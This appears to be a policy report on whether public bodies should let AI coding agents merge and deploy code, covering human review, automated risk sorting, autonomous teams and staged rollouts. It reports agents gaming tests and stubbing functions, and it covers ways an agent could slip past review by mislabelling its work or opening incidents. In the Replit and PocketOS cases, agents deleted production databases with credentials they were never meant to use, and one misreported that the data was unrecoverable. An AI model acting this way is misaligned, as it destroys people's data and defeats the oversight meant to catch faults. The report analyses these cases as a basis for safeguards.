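A small council may have a team of one, as USWDS did, or no developer at all. Several councils could share a reviewer, or their developers could read each other's changes. Councils could also split the review between two people. A benefits officer would check the figures and dates against the regulations, which is the check that matters for the 1 July error. An engineer at the supplier, other than the one who ran the agent, would read the code.

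These arrangements have weaknesses. A shared reviewer won't know every council's systems well and may have a long queue, and the supplier's second engineer answers to the same managers and deadlines as the first. If a council still can't find anyone who understands a change, a strict supporter of human approval would say it shouldn't let an agent make that change. That is sensible for a new feature but much harder to defend for a security update, because a council that leaves a known flaw open for months while it looks for a reviewer may be less safe than one that installs the update unread.

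## The case for letting routine changes through on automated checks

To resolve its dilemma over security updates, the small council could decide in advance which kinds of change may go live once the automated checks pass. Staff would then read only the changes that could do serious harm. For example, the council might approve small updates to common libraries as a class but still require a person to review anything that affects eligibility or payments.

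The main argument for this middle position is that agents can produce code faster than people can read it. Letting routine changes such as spelling corrections through on automated checks gives reviewers more time for changes to things like eligibility rules. At Meta, which owns Facebook, each developer submitted 51 per cent more changes a month than a year earlier, and the typical change was about twice as long, so each developer submitted roughly three times as much code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than 80 per cent of the increase in changes to agents, and reports that a falling share of changes got a review within 24 hours. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes similar growth at Spotify, which revised its testing, monitoring and rollback arrangements in response.

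### Standard changes

IT departments have long approved some changes by category. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, calls these standard changes. BMC, which sells IT management software, describes them as low-risk, well-understood and fully documented changes that staff can make without asking for approval again. Atlassian's *How change management works in Jira Service Management* gives adding memory or storage as an example. More unusual changes often go to a change advisory board, a group of technical and business staff who consider each proposal. According to *ITIL 4 Practitioner Change Enablement* (Karu, 2023), an organisation can skip or fully automate many of the formal steps when one team can do the work with little effect on others.

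A type of change usually gets standard status after succeeding under ordinary approval. Stanford University IT's *Change Types* requires three to five trouble-free runs. The board then approves a template that lets staff vary details such as a version number or a server name. Britain's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) applies a similar rule to whole services. According to Defra's *Deploy a service*, a change request takes ten working days to approve, but a team with three successful releases in a row can apply for standard status. With that status, the team must give notice by 16:30 the day before a release and can release up to five times a day during working hours on weekdays.

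Defra's developers still review code before merging it, but with standard status they don't have to wait ten days. The middle position would also let some changes through without a person reading them, as GOV.UK already does with certain library updates.

Three clean runs are weak evidence for going that far. If one in ten changes of some kind goes wrong, there is still a 73 per cent chance that the first three all go well. It would take about 300 clean runs to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a hundred fail. A run may also look clean only because nobody noticed the fault, as with the £16,190 threshold.

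Stanford's rule also assumes that staff repeat a task "with no deviation". A language model may do the same task differently each time, so a good record built up by developers or an older model is a poor guide to the agent's next attempt. A public body would have to grant the status based on each agent's own record, and require a new record after a change of model. *Change Management*, from Metro State, an American university, also requires a standard change to have a defined trigger, which would exclude an agent that looks for things to improve.

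Defra and Stanford don't specify what would make a change lose its standard status. EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, regularly reviews its lists of standard changes, and ServiceNow's *Modify or retire a standard change template* explains how to withdraw a template in the company's software. Periodic reviews may come too late for agents, because an agent can repeat a faulty change hundreds of times before the next review. It would be safer to suspend the whole class of changes after one harmful error until somebody has found the cause.

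### What the DORA surveys found about approval

The best-known evidence against heavy approval procedures comes from DORA, a research programme that began in 2015 and now belongs to Google. It surveys software professionals about how their teams work and how well their releases go, then looks for statistical links between the answers.

Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, who started the DORA research programme, reported in their 2018 book *Accelerate* that teams needing approval from an outside manager or board delivered software more slowly and took longer to restore service after a failure. The share of these teams' changes that caused a failure in production was no lower. Forsgren, Humble and Kim concluded that such approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all", as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

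DORA's 2019 report again found no evidence that formal outside review was associated with fewer failures. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* offers the explanation, supported by the survey data, that slow approval leads teams to save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier.

This finding concerns approval boards far removed from the work, not colleagues who read the code. DORA recommends that someone other than the author review changes, supported by automated tests. It also warns against treating all changes equally, because reviewers then can't concentrate on the ones that need attention. DORA's advice therefore supports sorting changes by risk, but not merging them without anyone reading them.

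Surveys of this kind also can't establish cause and effect. Suppose a department sets up a board because its old benefits system keeps failing, and the board brings failures down to the average elsewhere. A survey would find no link between boards and failures, even though this board had worked. Respondents also judge their own teams, and they can't report faults that nobody has noticed. Such data are too weak to support the conclusion that a board is "worse than none".

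The approval findings predate AI coding tools, and DORA's later surveys give some reason for caution. *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026), a report by the software vendor Encore, cites DORA's 2024 estimate that each 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 per cent fall in the speed and volume of delivery and a 7.2 per cent fall in its stability. In the 2025 survey, which drew nearly 5,000 responses (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*), heavier AI use was associated with faster but still less stable delivery, as the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) pointed out. These findings, too, are correlations in self-reported data, and they mostly concern developers who use AI tools for part of the day, not agents that merge their own work.

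In June 2026 Google published findings from a DORA report on the financial return from AI coding. *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT, summarises the report's warning that testing and change approval become bottlenecks when developers produce code much faster. A public body that responds by dropping approvals would rely more on its tests just when they had more code to check, so it should improve the tests first.

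### How Meta sorts changes

Meta has tried the middle position on a very large scale with RADAR, a system that selects which changes can merge without human review. Many of the changes it evaluates come from an AI agent that follows a runbook, a stored set of instructions for a task such as deleting unused code.

A runbook qualifies only if, over the previous 60 days, its changes caused no production incidents and people rejected or reversed few of them. It must also have enough merged changes to judge its record. Meta limits how many changes a runbook can merge in a day, and it permanently blocks particular runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas.

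Every change from an approved runbook then passes through three filters. Fixed rules exclude some code, including code covered by American financial-reporting law. A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Finally, a language model reviews the code, and its confidence that every part is safe must score at least eight out of ten. If a change fails any filter, it goes to a person; otherwise it merges after a delay, during which people can still reject it. For scripted edits that involve no language model, Meta can approve the script once and let all its changes through, which is much closer to the old standard change.

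By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. People reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. The median review time was 35 per cent lower. RADAR selects the safest changes, which would probably have caused few incidents under any kind of review, so the low incident rate is weaker evidence for automated checks than it appears. Adams and colleagues, who work at Meta, acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random. A fairer test would send a random half of the qualifying changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

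In one example setting, the risk score flags 10 per cent of changes and catches 60 per cent of those that would cause an incident. Out of 10,000 changes, of which 50 would cause an incident, it would flag 1,000 and catch 30. About one in 33 flagged changes would cause an incident, compared with one in 450 of the rest. The remaining 20 harmful changes would go unflagged, and only the other checks could stop them. Few councils have enough recorded incidents to build a score like this, so most would have to sort changes by written rules.

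### Sorting five changes

The University of North Texas System, a group of public universities, has rules of this kind. Its *Change Enablement* includes questions about how often staff have made a change successfully and how well they have tested it. Other questions cover how critical the service is, how many users a failure would affect, and how long the outage and recovery would last.

A wrong threshold in government software doesn't cause an outage, so asking whether staff can undo both the change and its effects on people is more useful than asking only about the change. The table applies four questions to five hypothetical changes.

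| Change | What it touches | Who it affects | Can staff undo it? | How well do tests cover it? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction on a help page | Displayed text | Readers, slightly | Yes, in minutes | It needs little testing | Automatic |
| Small library update | Possibly every page | All users | Usually | Well, if tests exercise the functions that use the library | Automatic, unless the library handles logins or payments |
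| New date format | Displayed text, or data sent elsewhere | Readers, or everyone in the data | Easily on a page, with difficulty in stored records | Often poorly | Automatic for display only, otherwise a person |
| Eligibility rule | Who qualifies | Claimants, including people wrongly turned away | The code, but not the decisions already made | Poorly, if the author misread the law and wrote the tests | A person |
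| Login setting | Access to accounts | All account holders | The setting, but not an intrusion | Ordinary tests rarely imitate an attacker | A person |

The date format is the hardest change to classify. Suppose an agent puts the month first in a file of claim dates, but the system that receives the file still reads the day first. That system would read 3 April as 4 March. It would probably reject 25 April, because there is no month 25, and somebody might investigate. Of the 365 dates in an ordinary year, 132 would silently turn into a different date, 221 would fail, and 12, such as 4 April, would come through unchanged, so a test that used only 4 April would pass.

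Deciding whether a library update is routine depends partly on the supplier's own label. The USWDS update that changed how disabled buttons looked wasn't marked as breaking, so a rule that relied on the release notes would have let it through. A public body could also suspend automatic approval when a bad deployment would be especially unwelcome, such as in the week before a benefit deadline. GOV.UK sometimes freezes deployments at such times, according to *The development pipeline*.

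Government rules already sort some changes by significance. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, written for cloud services that US agencies use, has categories for "adaptive" and "transformative" changes. A later section covers the tiers a public body should adopt for agents.

### When the label is wrong

This approach depends on classifying each change correctly. An agent that classifies its own work can pass a risky change off as routine by mistake, without any deception. If it wrongly treats a date format as affecting only the display, it will write the wrong code and then label the change as routine because of the same error.

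Existing change systems may let an agent avoid review. According to ServiceNow's *State model and transitions*, standard changes skip the assessment and authorisation stages, and users can switch a new request from one type to another before any approvals exist. WaTech, Washington State's technology agency, allows automatic approval of an urgent change if it relates to an open incident of high or critical priority, under its *Change Management Policy* (2024). That is reasonable when staff open the incidents, but an agent that could open an incident and set its priority could meet both conditions by itself.

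A correctly described edit can also have unexpected effects. Suppose a developer once misspelt a status in the code as "recieved", and the payment program looks for exactly that spelling. An agent then corrects it in only one place. The edit swaps two letters and looks like the safest change in the table, but it stops new applications from moving on to payment.

Supporters of the middle position can reply that the agent shouldn't choose a change's class. A separate program can assign it from the files and data the change touches. Any change to GOV.UK's folder of rates would go to a person, however the agent described it, and so would a change to any file that nobody had classified. This would catch the £16,190 error if a reviewer compared the figure with the regulations. It would also stop the "recieved" edit from passing as a correction to a help page, because the word is in the software's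 code.

File paths don't show everything a change can affect, though. A rounding function might be in a general folder, separate from the eligibility rules that rely on it. A public body could catch many such cases by running the old and new versions of the software on the same past claims. A routine change shouldn't alter any of the results, so if one differs, a person has to review the change. The method works only for situations that the past claims cover, and the body would have to protect the claimants' data.

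The agent must also be unable to edit the rules that sort its work or the tests that decide whether a routine change passes, so its account should not have write permission for either. Meta takes a step in this direction by excluding runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that agents don't alter its test systems without human oversight. Limits on permissions are more dependable, because a filter on names is easy to get around, even by accident.

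The last safeguard is to send a random sample of supposedly routine changes to a person before they go live. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 such changes a month, 20 of them wrongly classed as routine, and people review a random 5 per cent. The chance that at least one of these errors reaches a reviewer is 64 per cent in the first month and 95 per cent within three months. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors, the chances of catching at least one fall to 40 and 78 per cent. Most of the wrongly classed changes would still go live unread, but the team would probably learn within a few months that its rules had a gap.

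The same 5 per cent sample is much less useful to a small council. With 40 routine changes a month and the same error rate, the council would have about five wrongly classed changes a year, and the sample would have only a 23 per cent chance of including any of them. Reviewing a quarter of the changes would raise that chance to 76 per cent. This would cost £2,400 a year at the £20 a review assumed earlier, if the council had someone available to do the reviews.

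## The case for agents that merge and deploy on their own

A council with nobody to review even a sample of its agent's changes could either stop using the agent or let it merge and deploy everything. People who favour full autonomy see the second option as more than a last resort. They think people should specify what the software has to do and leave agents to write, check and release it. Instead of reading code, staff would watch the live system and restore the previous version if something went wrong.

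### Two teams that stopped reading code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built a product without writing any code by hand. From late August 2025, its engineers gave tasks to Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex opened a pull request for each task, asked other agents to review it and kept revising until they raised no more objections. People could review the pull requests but didn't have to, and the agents often merged their own. The team started with three engineers, and after five months the product had about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests.

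Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He has a point about waiting. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading a million lines once takes 2,500 hours. That is about five months' work for three people, so the team would have needed as many readers as engineers.

Mistakes were easy to correct partly because of who used the product. It was an internal beta with hundreds of users at OpenAI and some outside testers, so anyone who hit a fault could presumably tell the engineers. But if a benefits calculator wrongly shows that someone is ineligible, that person has no reason to suspect a fault. Lopopolo himself says the approach would be irresponsible for a team that makes few changes. A council that makes 40 changes a month, compared with his team's 300 or so, could probably wait for a person to review each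 one.

The code also deteriorated because Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the project, including poor ones, and engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote their standards down as rules and had agents look for violations in the background. Lopopolo doesn't yet know whether code produced this way will stay coherent over the years, which matters for government because some benefits systems run for decades. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on his post with the same title, suggests directing human effort to where it matters most instead of trying to eliminate it, which is close to the middle position.

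The AI team at StrongDM, a security software company, bans people from writing or reviewing code, according to McCarthy (2026) in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. Willison (2026), a developer who saw a demonstration, connects this to the "dark factory", a level of automation at which nobody looks at the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the approach inverts how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it.

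One answer is that whoever specifies the result can be responsible for it. In a benefits service, this might even improve on code review, because a benefits officer who can't read code can still look at a list of 40 households and say which should qualify. If the software gives the same answers for all 40, the officer can explain those results to a claimant, which a manager who only switched on an agent couldn't do. However, the software might still be wrong about other households.

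### Tests that the building agent can't see

McCarthy's team found early on that its agent took shortcuts to pass narrow tests, such as writing a function that always returned "true". An agent with access to the tests can also rewrite them to match its code. The team therefore writes "scenarios", which describe what a user should be able to do from start to finish, and often keeps them outside the codebase. A language model can then judge what share of the attempts would probably satisfy the user. Similarly, researchers who train AI models hold back some data to check whether a model has learned anything general.

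To run the scenarios safely, the team built imitations of the outside services its software depends on, including Slack and Google Docs. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. But an agent that builds an imitation can build its own mistakes into it. For example, if the agent wrongly assumes that another department's system reads dates month first, its imitation of that system can do the same, and a file with its dates in the wrong order will pass.

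Hidden tests also have to include the right cases. If 40 test households have random incomes between £0 and £40,000, there is a 48 per cent chance that none of them falls between £16,190 and £16,910. A calculator with the two digits swapped would then pass. A single household on £16,900 would expose the error every time. The tests also stop being hidden if the agent sees the expected answer after every failure, because it can then adjust its code to fit those households. A public body could keep a separate set of cases and run it only once, just before release.

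A satisfaction score is a poor measure of software that calculates legal entitlements. Satisfying 98 per cent of users may be very good for a writing tool, but a calculator that is right for 98 per cent of 50,000 claimants gives the other 1,000 the wrong answer. McCarthy reports no figures for faults that reached StrongDM's customers, so his account explains the method but doesn't show how well it works.

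### Translating Bun into another language

The rewrite of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, is better evidence. Developers download Bun more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. At the peak, about 64 instances of Anthropic's Claude worked at once. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, so he has an interest in making Claude look good.

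The agents' code had to pass Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million individual checks. The suite is written in a third language, TypeScript, so it worked on the new version without translation. Sumner says the agents did not skip or delete any tests. At least two other agents checked each agent's code for faults. They saw the change but none of the author's reasoning, and they caught several errors that would have crashed the program.

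Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when they went wrong, for example when they replaced difficult functions with empty ones so that the code would compile. He compared much of the old and new code side by side, made sure the tests were really running, and merged the result himself. Bun is therefore evidence that agents can write and check a huge change under close supervision, but not that they can do so with full autonomy.

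Even so, at least 19 new faults got through, though the team has since fixed them all. In one, the agents left in a temporary placeholder that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects ran into the limit. Sumner also counts 128 bugs from the last Zig version that the new version fixes. That is a good result for a million lines of new code, but few old benefits systems have a test suite like Bun's, and a council that hands such a system to agents would miss more faults.

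### A Treasury official's private game

Sam Corcos, the Treasury technology chief who also oversees USWDS, lets agents merge code in Legatum, a strategy game he works on in his spare time. In November 2026, critics noticed that the game was receiving constant updates while a Treasury bureau dealt with a cyberattack. Corcos replied that the updates came from agents that "plan, write, test and merge code on their own" on his home computer, according to *Correcting the Record* (Rouvin, 2026). Some updates followed his direct feedback to the agents, according to a 404 Media report cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump's Treasury Tech Chief Faces Scrutiny for Vibecoding a Video Game* (2026). GitHub users complained on the project's page, and Claude closed the thread about eight hours later (Tom's Hardware, *US Treasury information chief spent three days vibecoding Civilization game clone*).

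Corcos says he runs the game entirely on personal accounts and uses no government resources. The game is not evidence of how the Treasury changes its own systems. It is also an easy setting for full autonomy, because a broken game harms nobody.

### What public bodies might gain

For public bodies, the case starts with security. Attackers can compare a corrected program with the old one to find the flaw it fixes, so releasing a fix puts everyone who hasn't installed it in more danger. A council might share a reviewer who comes once a fortnight. If attackers start to exploit a flaw five days after the fix appears, and the fix is equally likely to appear on any day of the fortnight, the council has a 64 per cent chance of still being exposed when the attacks begin. An agent that installed the fix within the hour would avoid this.

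AI may also find more flaws, which someone then has to fix. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Department Wants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*, Corcos hoped in April 2026 to get access to Mythos, an Anthropic model then available only to a limited number of institutions, so that the Treasury's technology team could look for vulnerabilities.

Public bodies already fall behind on less urgent repairs. USWDS has a backlog, and some federal agencies left accessibility problems unfixed after auditors reported them. Neither example shows that human review causes the delay. An agent that only proposed repairs would also help a short-staffed team, as long as the team could keep up with reading its proposals.

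The security argument is strongest for fixes that a supplier has already written and tested, but the middle position can also allow those. Full autonomy makes more of a difference when the flaw is in a public body's own code and the agent has to write the fix itself. No other organisation has run that fix, so any mistake in it will probably be found only after release, and the public body needs a way to limit the damage until then.

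### Releasing a change to a few people first

A staged rollout sends a change to a small share of users first and to more users only if it works. A benefits form might receive 20,000 submissions a day, of which 0.5 per cent normally end in an error. The release system sends 1 per cent of the submissions, about 200 a day, to the agent's new version. If that version fails 5 per cent of the time, it would produce about ten errors on the first day instead of one. A rule that halts the rollout at the fifth error would stop the faulty version that day about 97 per cent of the time, and it would stop a sound version less than once in 200 releases. Five people would have seen an error by the time the rollout stopped, whereas a full release would produce about 1,000 errors a day.

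Small councils get less protection. One that receives 200 forms a day would have to test the new version on half its claimants for two days to gather the same evidence. The rule also counts only errors that the system records. A calculator with the wrong threshold records none, however slowly it is rolled out. A later section covers how long such faults last.

After a halt, the release system sends everyone back to the previous version. This works only if the old version can still read the data. If the new version stores dates in a different format, the old one may misread the dates people have entered since the release. Teams can avoid this by having the new version store dates in both formats until they are sure they won't need to go back.

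Sumner merged the new Bun on 14 May but staged its rollout, offering it only as a "canary", an early version that users could choose if they were willing to report problems. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used it since a release on 17 June, and Sumner says "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found evidence that it contained the unreleased version. A benefits department can't expect claimants to volunteer like this, but its own staff could use a new version first.

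An update from the security company CrowdStrike shows what can happen when a change is not released in stages. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent new threat-detection settings to its customers' Windows computers all at once, and a fault in the settings crashed the computers. No AI agents were involved, but a bug in one of CrowdStrike's automated checks had let the settings through. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had affected about 8.5 million machines, including many in hospitals and airlines. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 per cent of those machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed in that stage.

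Withdrawing CrowdStrike's update didn't repair the machines that had already crashed. Many couldn't start up properly to receive a correction, so staff had to fix them by hand. CrowdStrike had designed these updates to go out quickly because they respond to new attacks, and it promised afterwards to release them in stages. An agent that installs urgent security fixes raises the same conflict between speed and caution. But even an urgent fix can usually run on a few machines for an hour before wider release, which would have been more than enough time to expose the fault in CrowdStrike's update.

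### What rollback can't undo

Restoring old software doesn't reverse what the new software did while it was live. Say an agent misreads a rule about annual reviews, and overnight the system stops payments to 3,000 households and sends each a letter. A caseworker notices at nine in the morning, and the team restores the old version in five minutes. The households have still missed a payment, some of them can't pay their rent, and the letters are in the post. If a change lets claimants see one another's records, rolling it back doesn't undo the disclosure.

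In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a service that turns plain instructions into software. The agent deleted the app's production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change anything. By SaaStr's account, the agent had direct access to production and went ahead despite eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production at the time, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

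The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces that "the rollback did work". The app was a demonstration, but it contained real data, and heise online puts his loss at about 100 hours of work. SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones and added a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change live code.

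The outcome was worse at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment when it encountered a credential that didn't match. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent then looked for another credential, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the production database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

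Crane, who founded PocketOS, had created that credential to manage web addresses and says he didn't know it could also delete data. The backups available to him were deleted along with the volume, so he restored a three-month-old copy. When customers arrived to collect rental cars on Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

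When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treats this as a confession, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation after the event whether or not it is accurate. The agent's access is easier to establish because Railway confirms it.

Crane wrote his account before he knew whether he would get the data back. Abdelwahab wrote in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company later recovered all of it, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, it still couldn't tell Crane whether they would help.

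Both agents deleted the data through their direct access to it, not by merging or deploying a change, so hidden tests and a staged rollout would not have applied. Requiring a person to read every pull request wouldn't have helped either, because there wasn't one.

### Narrow credentials and separate backups

People who favour autonomy can accept all this and still argue that public bodies should restrict what agents can reach. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered credentials limited to a single project or environment, although its setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A credential limited to staging couldn't have deleted the production database. But PocketOS presumably needed its credential to work on live web addresses, and Abdelwahab mentions limits only on where a project credential works, not on which operations it allows. Crane wants both kinds of limit, so that a credential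 for changing a web address can't delete anything.

An agent with full autonomy doesn't need a credential for the live database. It can merge a change and leave the rest to a separate release system, as GOV.UK's developers do. That system holds the credentials, runs the hidden tests and manages the rollout. Without the credentials, an agent can't reach the live database the way the agents at Replit and PocketOS did. It could still write a change that deletes records once deployed, so the release system also needs to block such changes or run them from an account that can't delete records. Files that the agent can open should contain no other credentials.

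Backups need to be recent and out of the agent's reach. A service that takes 400 applications a day could lose up to 400 of them if it backs up nightly, but about 17 at most if it backs up hourly. Staff also need to practise restoring the backups. At Replit the agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered, and at Railway it took more than a day for anyone to say. A public body that had restored its database the month before would already know that it could recover from a backup.

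Railway also changed how deletion works. Data deleted from its dashboard could already be recovered for 48 hours, and the same now applies to data deleted by requests from other programs, such as the agent's. Abdelwahab describes the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". A benefits department could apply it by putting a two-working-day hold on letters and on decisions to stop payments, so that staff could cancel them. Payments that claimants are owed would go out as normal. The hold would help the 3,000 households only if somebody noticed the error in those two days.

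Exposed data is harder to deal with, because the harm is done as soon as the wrong person sees it. Restricting the agent's access doesn't solve this, because the live software has to read claimants' records, and a fault the agent introduces can show them to anyone. A staged rollout would expose fewer people, but a page that displays somebody else's records may load without errors, so the rollout may not halt. If no person reads the change, the main protection left is a hidden test that logs in as one claimant and tries to open another's file, provided somebody has thought to write one.

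## Do human reviewers catch what agents get wrong?

A careful reviewer might notice that a change lets one claimant open another's file, even if nobody had written a test for it. The three positions differ first on how often reviewers catch such problems, and the case for having a person approve every change depends most on the answer.

### What a reader of the code can see

An agent's change can contain faulty logic, a security hole, a misreading of policy or an edit that nobody asked for. The unrequested edit is usually the easiest to spot. If the task was to correct a threshold and the pull request also alters the login page, the list of changed files shows it. The reviewer still has to check that list, because agents occasionally misdescribe their own changes, according to research cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026).

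Reviewers can see faulty logic when the whole mistake is in the changed lines, such as "less than" where the rule says "no more than". It is much harder to see when it depends on code elsewhere, as with the misspelt "recieved" that a payment program was looking for. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. In 98 open-source projects, 46 per cent of the bugs were visible in the changed lines. In two huge repositories at one company, only 23 per cent were. Finding the others required knowing the project, reading other files or running the program. The percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the bugs. An old benefits system probably resembles the company's code more than it resembles a typical open-source project.

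Security holes often come from missing code rather than wrong code. For example, a new page that displays a claim may work perfectly but lack the line that checks who is requesting it. Reviewers tend to find such omissions only if they look for them.

Reviewers may not be able to tell from the code that an agent has misread a policy. When the agent overlooked the 1 July date and applied the new threshold to everyone, its code worked as the agent intended, so two engineers could read every line and approve it. To catch the error, someone has to compare the change with the regulations.

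### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, a business software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI.

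The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards, so the number with a human comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number without one rose from about 61 to 245.

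The usual warning signs changed little. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues call "essentially flat", and the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. A manager could easily conclude from these figures that quality had not declined.

The revert rate can stay flat while more faults go unnoticed, because a team only reverts the faults it notices. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes, 20 of them faulty, and reverts the half it notices. Its revert rate is 1 per cent, and 10 faults remain in the live system. A year later it makes 2,000 changes, 80 of them faulty, but reads them less carefully and notices only a quarter of the faults. It reverts those 20 changes, so the rate is still 1 per cent, but 60 faults remain. The revert rate also leaves out any faults the team may have repaired with a new change, and at this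 company bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall.

He and his colleagues looked for that too. Within a week or two of merging an AI-written pull request, developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but the increase was almost the same for new features, probably because they were just busier. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It can't rule out a slow build-up of undiscovered faults, and the researchers say their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is becoming harder to maintain.

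The company was also an unusually favourable place to try this because it had no limit on its budget for AI tools. In its repositories from before 2022, output rose by only about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, which could be due to chance. Public bodies with old systems may see a much smaller increase in changes than the headline figure.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

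Evidence from open-source projects is broader but less complete. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61.4 per cent had no recorded review and about 23 per cent had been reviewed only by AI tools. A person had visibly taken part in the remaining 15.9 per cent.

Projects merged many of the pull requests that had no recorded review. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects merged 24,014 of 33,596 agent pull requests, apparently from the same collection. Even if none of the rejected pull requests had a recorded review, at least 11,039 of the merged ones, or 46 per cent, had none either.

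Duma and colleagues count a pull request as unreviewed if it has no review comments, so their count may include some that a maintainer read carefully and approved without comment. Nearly two-thirds of the pull requests came from one product, OpenAI's Codex, so the totals largely reflect how people use that tool.

Human involvement was about equally low for agents' and people's pull requests. In projects that had both, humans visibly took part in 30.1 per cent of the agents' and 30.8 per cent of the people's. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2 per cent on people's. Using the number of comments to measure oversight will therefore overstate how much people evaluate agents' work.

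Reviewers also don't seem to check changes more closely when a developer using AI is less familiar with the code. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), projects closed most pull requests by people working with AI without any explicit review. Pull requests from developers with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. When people worked without AI, developers with little ownership waited longer than core members, which seems safer.

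Comparisons of quality are mixed. Research summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's. But many rejections have little to do with faults in the code, because reviewers often abandon a pull request or find that it duplicates another. Zhong and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code. At the company that doubled its output, the number of rounds didn't differ, but AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge.

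A study by Rahman and Shihab, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that developers modify agents' code less often than people's after it is merged, but that a larger share of the modifications are corrections. Unmodified code may be sound, or nobody may have read it since the merge. None of these figures gives the share of faults that reviewers caught, because nobody knows how many faults there were.

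Yang and colleagues built a collection of 500 bugs that reviewers had found before the merge and 500 that people found afterwards. They write that humans alone caught 50 per cent of these bugs, but their choice of bugs guaranteed that result, so it doesn't show what share reviewers catch. The human share would be lower if the collection could include bugs that nobody has ever found.

Human reviewers sometimes stop serious harm. In July 2026, an outside developer and a maintainer stopped harmful code proposed by an agent being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

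### Approving without checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. If an agent describes its pull request as "Updates the threshold to match the new regulations", a reviewer may confirm that the number has changed and the tests pass without opening the regulations. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that detailed, authoritative-looking descriptions encourage this. It also cites research by Sabouri and colleagues in which developers ultimately kept only 52 per cent of AI suggestions, which suggests that their initial acceptance was often a poor guide to the code's quality.

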